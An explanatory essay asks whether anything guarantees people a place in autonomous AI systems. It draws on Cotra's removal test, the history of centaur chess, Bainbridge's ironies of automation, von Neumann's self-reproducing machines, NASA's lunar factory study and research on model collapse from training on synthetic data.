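# Does machine autonomy displace humans, and does anything guarantee them a place in AI systems?

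## The question, and a test of whether people are needed

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine acts without human instruction or help. A thermostat has a little autonomy in a narrow job. Much more is possible for an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a bank account. As machines have become more autonomous, an old worry about machinery has returned in a general form. The worry is that people build systems to do work for them, and perhaps nothing in physics or computing ensures that people stay part of those systems.

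Discussions of whether machine autonomy displaces people tend to confuse the claim that autonomous machines must eventually push people out with the claim that some fact about the world will always keep people necessary. These claims cannot both be true, but both are false if people keep a place in some possible futures and lose it in others, depending on what they build, buy and forbid. The lack of a guaranteed place therefore doesn't make displacement inevitable.

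A guaranteed place for people could come from four sources. The strongest would be a law of nature. If no machine could physically build a complete copy of itself, somebody would always have to build the next one. A theorem might provide a similar guarantee for computing by proving that no program can do some kind of thinking. An economic force would be a looser guarantee, and the usual candidate is the idea that people will always be the cheapest option for something, so employers will keep hiring them. The fourth source is rules that people make, such as a law that requires a pilot in the cockpit. Each can fail in its own way. A theorem covers only the machines that meet its assumptions, an economic force may keep people in work at a wage nobody can live on, and a parliament can repeal a rule.

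"Necessary" can also mean several things. It can mean that people participate in a system by doing some of its work, that the system depends on them, or that they control it, in the sense of being able to change what it aims at. Shoppers who scan their own groceries at a supermarket's self-service till participate. When a till locks because the weight in the bag looks wrong, it stays locked until an attendant comes over with a card, so the till depends on the attendant. The attendant cannot change the prices or decide what sets off the lock, but someone at head office can, and that person has control without ever touching a till. A second attendant who helps customers who would have managed anyway participates, though the shop would run without him. An argument that establishes participation, dependence or control may therefore leave the other two open. For instance, people could go on working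 in large numbers while they gradually lost influence over the economy and the state, a prospect known as gradual disempowerment.

### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra, who writes on forecasting AI, proposes a test of how much a sector depends on people in a post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI. The test asks how far the sector's output would fall if nobody could do any of the work that people now do in it. In farming, output would fall by 100%, because the ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle. Cotra thinks the same is true, and always has been, of every major sector of the economy.

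She guesses that farm yields would drop by well over 90% if farms instead had to do without tractors and other machines. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, meaning each makes the other more productive.

Cotra marks three thresholds on the way to doing without people. Adequacy comes when machines alone first produce anything at all, however painfully. Parity comes when removing the machines would cost more output than removing the people. Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output. An invented sector makes the arithmetic plain. Say it yields 100 with people and machines together, and 10 if the machines go and the people stay. Removing the machines therefore costs 90. What removing the people costs depends on how much the machines can do alone:

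| Output without people | Change from removing people | Change from removing machines | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −90 | none |
| 5 | −95 | −90 | adequacy |
| 20 | −80 | −90 | parity |
| 105 | +5 | −90 | supremacy |

Let *B* be the output of people and machines together, *H* the output of people alone, and *M* the output of machines alone. Adequacy means *M* > 0 and supremacy means *M* > *B*. Parity means *B* − *M* < *B* − *H*, which reduces to *M* > *H*. Parity therefore depends only on whether machines alone produce more than people alone, not on their joint output.

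The word "parity" can hide how much production still depends on people. In the invented sector, machines reach parity once their yield passes 10, when removing the people would still wipe out almost nine-tenths of production. On Cotra's guess about farming, machines that could bring in a tenth of today's harvest by themselves would already be past parity, but most of the world would starve on that harvest. The better people do without machines, the higher the bar for parity. Cotra's working definition of full automation in AI research is a loss of less than 25% if all the technical staff were fired. By her estimate, that threshold is only somewhat above parity in AI research, but in the invented sector it would be a yield of 75, far above parity.

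The test's result depends on where one draws the boundary of the sector and on how long one waits. A power station, for example, might run for hours with an empty control room and then stop for good. Nobody is likely to run the test because, as Cotra points out, no firm would hand its research to machines when they could only just do the work, so adequacy may pass unnoticed.

Still, this test is a better guide than a list of tasks on which machines beat people. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks from across the US economy, yet Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that the economic effects of AI stayed muted. A model can match an expert on each task in a set while the work as a whole still stops when the expert leaves. Self-sufficient AI goes beyond Cotra's thresholds for single sectors. It would be a population of AI systems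 that could survive and reproduce with no humans at all, and Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible within five to ten years.

### Chess

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess, and the game's history is detailed enough to give the thresholds rough dates. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) recalls playing thirty-two computers at once in Hamburg in 1985, shortly before he became world champion, and winning every game. Those machines could play a whole game unaided, so they had reached adequacy, if not much more. Kasparov narrowly beat IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1996, lost the rematch in 1997, and in 2003 tied two matches against programs that ran on commercially available servers.

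Juul (2010), in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess*, quotes Kasparov as saying that chess machines were too weak for an interesting match before 1994 and too strong after 2004. Parity with the best player in the world therefore fell somewhere in those years. Machines had overtaken ordinary players long before, since Kasparov put the machines of 1977 ahead of all but the top 5% of humans, according to Collins in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*.

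Kasparov responded to defeat by playing with the machine as a partner. In "advanced chess", each player consults a computer during the game. The first such event took place in León, Spain, in June 1998, where Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played six games with one chess program each, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3, by his account in the essay excerpted in *Computers and Humans* (2010). Six games are weak evidence, but the most likely explanation is that the computers gave both men the same powers of calculation and so removed much of Kasparov's advantage.

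Freestyle chess allowed any mixture of people and machines. A player who posts as Ozymandias (2019) counted eight events with $132,000 in prizes in one series, the PAL/CSS tournaments, between May 2005 and April 2008. *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reports that two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398 and using three computers, upset the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and his strong partner 2.5–1.5 in the final of the first event. ChessBase also reported at the time that the Hydra machines, which ran on 16 and 32 processors with special chess hardware, had already gone out in the main section.

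In the passage that *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces, Kasparov concluded from this that weak players with a good process beat a strong computer alone, and also beat a strong player whose process was worse. One tournament is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the claim fits Arno Nickel's assessment of the whole run of PAL/CSS tournaments. Nickel (2014), a correspondence grandmaster who directed a later event, writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the results favoured the human-computer teams, which players call centaurs, despite some spectacular wins for machines on their own.

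By 2014 the advantage had become small. Nickel's event had thirty entrants, and after 18 of 29 rounds the centaurs had won 24 games against pure engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, a lead of 53.5 points to 42.5. The humans chose between moves that the engines valued equally, compared programs that disagreed, and decided which lines deserved a deeper search. But 20 of their 24 wins came with the white pieces, which Nickel took as a sign that their strength lay mostly in exploiting an opening advantage. Against one privately built engine on powerful hardware, the centaurs scored evenly, with four wins, four losses and 22 draws. Luck could also account for some of the overall lead, since 37 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

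Three years later even that lead had gone. In the interim tables that Ozymandias compiled in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* after about twenty rounds, two entries listed as engines had 11.5 points, and three centaurs were half a point behind. Most entrants had drawn between 85% and 95% of their games. Ozymandias warned that the engine and centaur labels were not always right, so the comparison is rough. No later sponsored event had taken place when he wrote his history of freestyle chess in 2019, so it is uncertain when engines overtook centaurs. Today, according to Cotra, a human with an engine can still draw against an engine, provided that the human defers to it on every move, and is otherwise "pure deadweight". An engine alone gets more wins per dollar.

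So in chess, machines took at least ten years, and probably closer to twenty, to go from parity with people to supremacy. We can't safely assume the same interval for other work. Chess also leaves little room for a person to improve the score once nearly every game between strong engines ends in a draw, whereas a farm or a laboratory can always produce more.

People did not stop playing chess. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and by Kasparov's count in 2010 younger players had broken the record twenty times since, helped by databases and by software that gave any child a top-level opponent at home. Nobody needs a human to find the best move any more, but organisers of ordinary tournaments still ban engines because the public wants to watch people. Human players keep their place in these tournaments because of a rule that people made, and no theorem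 or law of nature guarantees it.

### The operator who could not be removed

Engineers who studied industrial plants in the 1970s and 1980s came away with a different impression from the one chess gives. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic statement of their view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be.

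She starts with the designer, who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him. The designer automates whatever he knows how to automate and leaves the operator the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. The main one is taking over when something goes wrong. But skills fade without use, so a person who has watched a smooth-running process for years is no longer an experienced operator when an emergency comes, and emergencies call for more skill than usual. He also lacks the current knowledge of the plant's state that manual operators used to build up by coming in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

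People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Firms install a computer because it decides faster and uses more variables than a person can, so an operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

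Bainbridge's operator is like the supermarket attendant with the card. The plant depends on him, but his control over it is poor. Ending the removal test too early would give a misleading answer, because a well-automated plant with nobody in it might produce normally for weeks until the first unusual fault.

None of this guarantees people a place. Bainbridge did write that there would always be substantial human involvement in automated systems, because automating some operations costs more than the product justifies and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. But the cost of automation can fall, and the public can change its mind. She also allowed that only a reliable automatic response will do for failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, and that if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should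 not build the plant. Her ironies describe machines that handle routine work and fail at exceptions, so they lose force to the extent that machines learn to handle exceptions too.

Bainbridge's ironies of automation have lasted well. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, looked for them in three fields that rely heavily on technology. More recently, a software practitioner's blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies them to offices where AI agents do the work and a person is supposed to step in if the agents go wrong.

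A bleaker view has since appeared in ergonomics, the study of people at work. It holds that buyers of work care about its cost and have no particular reason to care who or what does it. Mines without miners, dairy farms without farmhands and aircraft without pilots already exist, though no electorate voted for them. Engineers improve robots while managers redesign workplaces to suit them, so the gap between what robots can do and what a job requires narrows. Eventually, a workplace might have no room for people at all. On this view, the lists of things people do better than machines, which ergonomists have drawn up since 1951, are based more on wishful thinking than on evidence.

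This argument against a guarantee is hard to fault, and Bainbridge's two grounds offer little defence against it. It is weaker as a forecast. A mine without miners still needs people to maintain its trucks, supply its power and buy its ore, and if all of them vanished its output would fall to zero. The examples show people doing less of the work on site, but they do not yet show a sector that has stopped depending on people, and on Cotra's account no major sector has. The lack of a guarantee does not settle whether one ever will, because that depends on how prices, engineering and law develop.

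## Can a machine build copies of itself? Von Neumann's proof

Common sense suggests that no machine can make a complete copy of itself. A lathe is more complicated than the bolts it turns, and no number of cars could build the assembly line that made them. If machines can only make things simpler than themselves, each generation of machines will be simpler than the one that built it, until one can't build anything.

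Living things suggest the opposite. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped to design early electronic computers, pointed out in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, that organisms have offspring as complicated as themselves and that evolution has produced complicated organisms from simpler ones. He wanted to know which intuition holds for machines, and he gave a fuller answer in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. After his death, Arthur Burks edited these lectures and an unfinished manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

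### A blueprint that would have to contain itself

There is an argument that machines can only build machines simpler than themselves. A builder needs a complete description of the machine it is building, plus some apparatus for carrying out the description, so it seems to contain everything in its product and something more. Building a copy of itself seems even harder, because the machine would have to contain a description of itself. That description would be one of the machine's parts, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

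In the manuscript, von Neumann treated this as a counting problem. He pictured a machine laid out on squared paper, with each square in one of a fixed number of states. A plan of the machine must list each square's state, with commas between entries. A machine covering 10,000 squares therefore needs a plan of at least 20,012 squares, which cannot fit inside it.

He escaped by keeping the plan outside the machine and using it in two different ways. An English sentence can do the same thing:

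Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of all of it. The words in quotation marks are used twice, first as the text of the new instruction and then as something to copy, quotation marks included. They never have to describe themselves, so the regress does not start.

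Von Neumann's machine works on this principle, with physical parts in place of words. It floats in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts. Some handle signals, and others are rigid girders, "muscles" that contract, and tools that join or cut. When a loose part bumps into the machine, the machine tests it to identify it. A muscle, for example, contracts when stimulated. The description of a machine is a chain of girders, where a side piece at a joint stands for a one and a bare joint stands for a zero.

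The machine has three units. The constructor, *A*, reads a description and builds whatever it describes. Von Neumann took this idea from Alan Turing, who had shown in 1936 that one computing machine can imitate any other when given a description of it. The copier, *B*, duplicates a description without interpreting it. The controller, *C*, switches on the other two in the right order, attaches the copied description to the new machine, and releases the pair.

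Write φ for the description of the three units together, *A* + *B* + *C*. Reproduction then runs as follows:

| Step | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | one machine, one φ |
| *B* turns φ into three copies | one machine, three φ |
| *A* builds a machine from one copy and uses that copy up | two machines, two φ |
| *C* attaches one φ to the new machine and releases it | two machines, each with its own φ |

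In the 1949 lecture, the copier made only two copies of the description, which left the parent without one and unable to reproduce again. Burks pointed out that a third copy solves this.

Von Neumann argued that the proof is not circular, even though the machine appears in its own description. He had specified *A*, *B* and *C* completely, in terms that would work for any description, before he mentioned φ. φ is written and fed in only afterwards. The copier has a fixed size but can copy a description of any length, so a machine can pass on a plan longer than itself.

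Von Neumann thought that copying a machine directly, without a description, would probably fail. Examining a working machine's parts could set them going and change the machine, whereas reading a description leaves it unchanged. Later work narrowed this objection. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study, describes schemes by Richard Laing in which an active machine reads a passive one and builds from what it finds. It also reports James Thatcher's result that a machine can start with only part of its own description and infer the rest from its own behaviour. The infinite regress can therefore be avoided even without von Neumann's arrangement.

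Living cells use the arrangement von Neumann proposed. A cell reads its DNA to make proteins and separately copies the DNA for its offspring. Von Neumann compared his instruction chain to a gene in his 1948 lecture, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

### The threshold

Von Neumann thought the old intuition that a machine can only build things less complicated than itself was true of simple machines but not of complicated ones. Above some minimum number of parts, a machine can build its equal or its superior, and the process can become explosive. By "complication" he meant how much a thing can do. He admitted that nobody had a proper measure of this, and that counting parts was the crudest substitute. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but said he had no good estimate.

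The number depends heavily on what counts as a part. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. This robot needs almost no complexity because nearly all of the copy has already been built. Any threshold therefore depends on what the surroundings supply.

A machine can build its superior only in a qualified sense. If φ describes *A* + *B* + *C* plus some further device, the offspring will have that device although the parent did not. But the extra complexity was already in φ, since von Neumann held that a description is as complex as the thing it describes. His construction does not explain where better descriptions come from. They might come from a human engineer, an AI system that does engineering, or chance. A random change to the part of φ that covers the extra device passes to all later generations,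 so natural selection can act on it, although a random change to the three core units usually ends the line.

### What the proof takes for granted

The lectures only outlined the proof. The rigorous version is the squared-paper model, in which each square can be in any of 29 states and changes according to its neighbours. Von Neumann stopped work on it around 1953, leaving the design incomplete and errors in the manuscript. Burks corrected the errors and showed how to finish the machine. Edgar Codd obtained the same result in 1968 with eight states. The mathematical proof that a machine can copy itself without contradiction is therefore secure.

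Von Neumann's proof is about logic and leaves out most of the engineering. He said that by treating the parts as given, he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. His reservoir contains unlimited numbers of finished girders and muscles, so nobody has to mine, smelt or machine anything. He also put off the question of fuel, intending to add a battery to the list of parts later.

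The proof also leaves open how a machine would handle errors. The squared-paper machine is very sensitive to stray signals, and it can only build on blank squares because it has no general way to find out what is already there. A real machine would also have to cope with worn tools and misread instructions. Von Neumann discussed the general problem of errors after his 1948 lecture. Suppose a machine errs once in 10¹⁰ operations and its job takes 10¹² operations. It will make 100 errors on average, so it is useless. If three such machines do the job side by side, compare results after every operation, and accept the majority result, the job fails only if two machines err on the same operation. The chance of that is 3 × 10⁻²⁰ per operation, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ over the whole job, about one in 33 million.

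Three unreliable machines can thus make a reliable one, and no person has to check them. This assumes that the machines fail independently, because three machines with the same design fault would give the same wrong answer. Von Neumann also conceded that no scheme removes the possibility of error, since a machine that checks another can also fail. But a human inspector can fail too. When someone asked whether a machine could repair itself after damage, von Neumann saw no obstacle in principle. He thought metal generally doesn't heal as living tissue does because technology was still immature.

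### Energy and matter, but not people

Physics adds requirements that the logic leaves out. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder of an isolated system never falls, apart from tiny, brief fluctuations. Assembling scattered material into a working machine creates order, so the surroundings must become more disordered by at least as much. The builder therefore has to take in free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and give off waste heat. A machine in a sealed box with no energy supply could not keep copying itself indefinitely.

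This rules out making copies from nothing, but self-replication doesn't require that. Freitas and Gilbreath quote the mathematician John Kemeny, who remarked that if reproduction meant creating an object out of nothing, human beings couldn't reproduce either. A factory that supplies all its own needs is still an open system in the physicist's sense, because it takes in sunlight and ore and gives off waste heat and slag. Machines can manage these flows.

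Given water, sugar and a few mineral salts, a common gut bacterium such as *E. coli* can build a complete copy of itself in about an hour. Bacteria were reproducing for billions of years before people existed, so no law of nature requires a human to take part in self-reproduction.

Their example doesn't show that an industrial machine could do the same. A bacterium assembles itself from common elements at ordinary temperatures, using molecular machinery refined over a very long period of evolution. An industrial system would need furnaces, motors and computers, as well as the equipment that makes them, and how hard it would be to build such a system is an engineering question.

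### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers took up that question between June and August 1980, at a NASA study at the University of Santa Clara in California. They wanted a factory on the Moon that could enlarge or copy itself, because sending construction workers there would be expensive and dangerous. Freitas and Gilbreath edited the study's report.

The team worked out two designs. The more detailed one starts with a "seed" of 100 tonnes, roughly the load that four Apollo missions could have landed. Robots melt lunar soil into basalt slabs to make a floor, then unfold a circular factory on it, 120 metres across and roofed with solar cells. Mining robots strip the surrounding soil and carry it to a chemical section, which extracts the useful elements. A fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and an assembly section makes them into machines, including more of the factory. The team assumed that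 the seed could produce its own weight in new equipment in one working year. If the factory doubled every working year, it would be equivalent to 512 seeds in the tenth.

These figures were rough. The estimates for the separate subsystems add up to between 63 and 146 tonnes, and the power requirement ranges from under half a megawatt to 11.5 megawatts. Some requirements that looked demanding in 1980 no longer do. The team estimated that describing the seed would take 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory stick.

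The study's most useful idea here is closure, the share of its own parts, energy and information that a self-reproducing system can supply itself. Von Neumann avoided the question of closure by assuming a reservoir that already held every part. In a real factory, each missing capability requires another machine, whose parts the factory must also make. If each part requires an average of 0.9 new parts, a design that begins with 1,000 parts grows to 10,000 and stops there. If the average is one or more, the list never ends and the factory can never be complete. The team argued that the list does end, since the world's existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part and existing industry makes them all. That is true, but existing industry also spans the planet and relies on human workers. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy.

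Closing the last few per cent is expensive. Consider how much soil the factory must process for each kilogram it builds. For any one element, the amount is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the finished product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant manages to extract, which the team took to be 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains, so a product that is one-tenth aluminium needs about 1.6 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million. A product that is just 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms. This is one reason to wire a lunar factory with aluminium, as the designers did.

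The team did this calculation for three mixes of elements. In each case, the factory could supply over 90% of its own materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. Reaching 100% took 45 kilograms for the lunar factory's own mix of 18 elements and 2,984 kilograms for a mix of 84 elements based on American industry. The team concluded that the factory could in principle supply all its own materials, but that it might be cheaper to supply 90–95% and import the rest.

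### Who supplies the last four tonnes?

Earlier studies of space factories that made other products, not copies of themselves, had arrived at closure of 90–96%. One such design, published by the National Space Society, has an annual output of about 100,000 tons, of which about 4,400 tons come from Earth. The parts a factory cannot make are called "vitamin parts" because, like vitamins, they are small in quantity and the system fails without them. They tend to be microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

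A self-copying factory at the top of that range, with 96% closure by mass, would still need 4 tonnes of outside parts for each 100-tonne copy. The total grows with the number of factories, so going from 512 to 1,024 would take 2,048 tonnes of imported parts, and growth would stop if the shipments did. The 96% figure therefore greatly understates the dependence. On Cotra's removal test, a factory that makes everything except its computer chips produces no working copies once the chips run out.

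Whoever supplies the parts therefore has some control over the process, but that control is limited. Existing factories would keep working until their imported parts wore out, and a stockpile of 400 tonnes would be enough for another hundred copies. A second supplier could also step in. If the supplier were another automated system, the factories would no longer depend on people for those parts.

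A supplier can halt the copying by cutting off supplies, but this isn't full control, because the supplier may be unable to change what the factories make. In the NASA team's other design, people can override the factory's command system from outside at any time, whatever its degree of closure. The factory could also mine its materials and make all its own parts on site while operators on Earth directed it by remote control, in which case it would still depend on people for information.

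The gap may also be temporary. *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, a later proposal, starts with as little as 12 tonnes of remotely operated equipment on the Moon that can make only some of its own parts. Over about 20 years, the equipment would make more and more of them until it reached full closure and ran by itself. This projection comes from a simple model, and no factory yet builds a complete copy of itself from ore. On Earth, the hard parts are advanced chips and the plants that make them, and their supply depends more on present-day industry than on lunar geology.

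Physics therefore does not guarantee people a place in AI systems. A self-copying machine needs free energy, the right kinds of matter, and an error rate low enough for its copies to work. People can help to meet each of these requirements, but a solar panel can also supply energy, a mine can supply matter, and a majority vote among three computers can correct errors. Some dependence on people may well last a long time because the last few per cent of closure cost too much. That obstacle comes from the price of materials such as aluminium and copper, and an owner who wanted full independence badly enough could pay it.

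## Do AI systems need a constant supply of human data?

A factory that made all its own parts would still need knowledge of what to make and how to make it. According to an old argument, machines can get such knowledge only from people, because a machine returns only what people have put into it. If so, people would have a guaranteed place as suppliers of ideas. Today's AI systems seem to fit this argument, since they learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

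### What people put in

Ada Lovelace made the classic statement of the argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she warned against exaggerating the machine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

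Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, rejected this view in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). His evidence was a program that played checkers. By his account, it judged each possible move by giving weights to factors such as pieces won and freedom of movement. From time to time it stopped playing, worked out which weights fitted the games it had won better than those it had lost, and continued with the new weights. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

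That person was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes his central claim that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were the programmer's own, or followed from them by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel was defending Lovelace's position, even though his own program could beat him.

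Samuel was right that a program and its inputs determine the output. But a programmer can write a few lines of code that compute a million digits of pi while knowing only the first few. Samuel put the rules of checkers, the list of factors and the learning method into his program, but not the final weights, which he did not know. Those came from play. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that the program learned from games against itself as well as from human opponents and book games.

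Wiener and Samuel disagreed about control, and hardly at all about what the program did. Wiener thought the slogan gave people false comfort, because they took it to mean that they could always intervene in a machine they had made. He granted that people might in principle come to understand everything a machine does, but perhaps only long after it had finished. Samuel's reply does not answer this point, because the consequences of a person's own instructions can arrive too fast for that person to stop them.

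### Copies of copies

Lovelace's phrase fits modern AI badly, because nobody knows how to order a computer, step by step, to write a passable essay. Developers write a learning procedure and supply text, and the ability emerges from training. The argument that AI depends on people has therefore shifted from instructions to data. The new version is that AI-written text will fill the web, later models will train on it, and their quality will decay unless people keep supplying fresh material. Researchers call this decay model collapse.

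The reasoning rests on a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose *Y* carries some information about *X*, and someone makes *Z* from *Y* alone. Then *Z* cannot carry more information about *X* than *Y* did:

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A photocopy of a photocopy can be no sharper than the first copy. Software may turn a blurred photograph of a number plate into crisp digits, but if those digits are more accurate than the photograph alone allows, the software must have used other knowledge, such as what number plates usually look like.

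Suppose a model learns only from a collection of human text, and each later model learns only from the output of the one before it. Each generation can lose information about how people write, and later generations cannot recover it.

The theorem applies only if nothing else enters the chain, and it measures information but not the work needed to extract it. A 600-digit number that is the product of two primes completely determines those primes, yet finding them may be beyond any existing computer. Finding them would add no information in the theorem's sense, even if nobody had known them before. A machine can therefore become much more capable by processing what it already has.

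### The arithmetic of a shrinking bell curve

Suppose the heights of a large group of men follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, 49. A program draws 100 heights from this curve, fits a new curve to them, throws them away, draws 100 heights from the new curve, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It sets the mean to the sample's average, x̄, and the variance to

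σ̂² = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − x̄)²

This estimate tends to be slightly low, because 100 heights lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. Its expected value is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true variance, or 0.99 times for 100 samples. The shortfall compounds, so after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ of the original, or about 37%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 cm. The extremes of the distribution, which statisticians call its tails, disappear long before the middle does. About one man in 5,600 is two metres or taller on the original curve, compared with fewer than one in 500 million on a curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4.2 cm.

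Each refit moves the mean a little, so it does not stay at 175 cm. After 100 generations, the average squared shift equals the missing 63% of the variance. So if many separate chains began from the same curve, each would end up narrow, with a different centre, and their pooled heights would keep roughly the original spread. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for a similar benefit from variety among language models.

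Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the estimate, so the expected variance never changes. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance of a chain still goes to zero with this correction, so collapse still happens. A sum of money that either halves or grows by half each day, with equal chances, shows how both can be true. Its expected value stays constant, but one bad day and one good day leave only 75% of it. Nearly all such sums dwindle, while a few grow large enough to keep the average constant.

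The decay is slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of generations it takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a chain that drew a million heights each time would need something like a million generations. They also found that, in a simple model of word frequencies, a word that occurs λ times in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/*k*) chance of surviving *k* generations. For 100 generations, this lower bound is above 99.99% for a word that occurs 1,000 times, but only about 1% for a word that occurs once.

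### Nine generations of a language model

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, looked for the same decay in a real language model. They fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text called wikitext2. The tuned model then received each block of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicted the next 64. These predictions formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, which the team used to train the next generation of the model. They repeated the process up to generation 9 and ran each experiment five times.

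The researchers scored the models by perplexity on real text. A perplexity of 34 means a model is as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The rise was minor when the team mixed 10% of the original text into each generation's training data. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the team penalised repetition, perplexity doubled.

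This is good evidence that the effect exists outside simplified mathematical models, but weaker evidence about the future of AI. A perplexity of around 60 is far better than 115, so even the models that never saw the original text kept part of what the first had learned. The team also tested only fine-tuning of a small model, and decided against training larger ones from scratch because of the carbon emissions.

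### Keeping the old data

The experiment's most doubtful assumption is that each generation's output replaces all earlier data, since old web pages don't disappear when a company trains a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the original data with adding to it, using small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Error on real test stories rose with each generation when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to them.

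Quantity alone did not explain the difference. When the team replaced the originals with a growing pile of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. The mathematics of a simplified linear model shows why. Each generation adds an error, and what matters is how far later training dilutes it. Counting the first model's error as 1, the total after 100 generations is:

| What each generation trains on | Sum of errors | After 100 generations |
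|---|---|---|
| the latest synthetic data only | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 100 |
| synthetic data only, in growing amounts | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | about 5.2 |
| the original data and all synthetic data since | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | at most about 1.6 |

The sums in the first two rows grow without limit, but the third never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), even though the original data's share of the total shrinks toward zero.

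The result has limits. Image models trained on an accumulating set of face pictures still got worse, though slowly, and stopped producing minor details such as glasses. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories that served as the "real" data, so it shows the value of keeping the original data, whether people or models wrote them.

Other results seem contradictory. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Much of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Position* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, identifies eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of all variety, and the loss of rare cases. In one image experiment, error doubled by the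 fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred because error had stopped rising. Similarly, a model's error can stay bounded even when extra data no longer reduce it.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, since AI companies keep their human data, filter what they collect and train on more of it. Two of the four authors worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so they are partly defending their own results. All four expect models to lose rare material, though they cannot tell how much or how fast. They concede that nobody has proved a limit on the decline in the most realistic case, where companies train on only a sample of the accumulated data.

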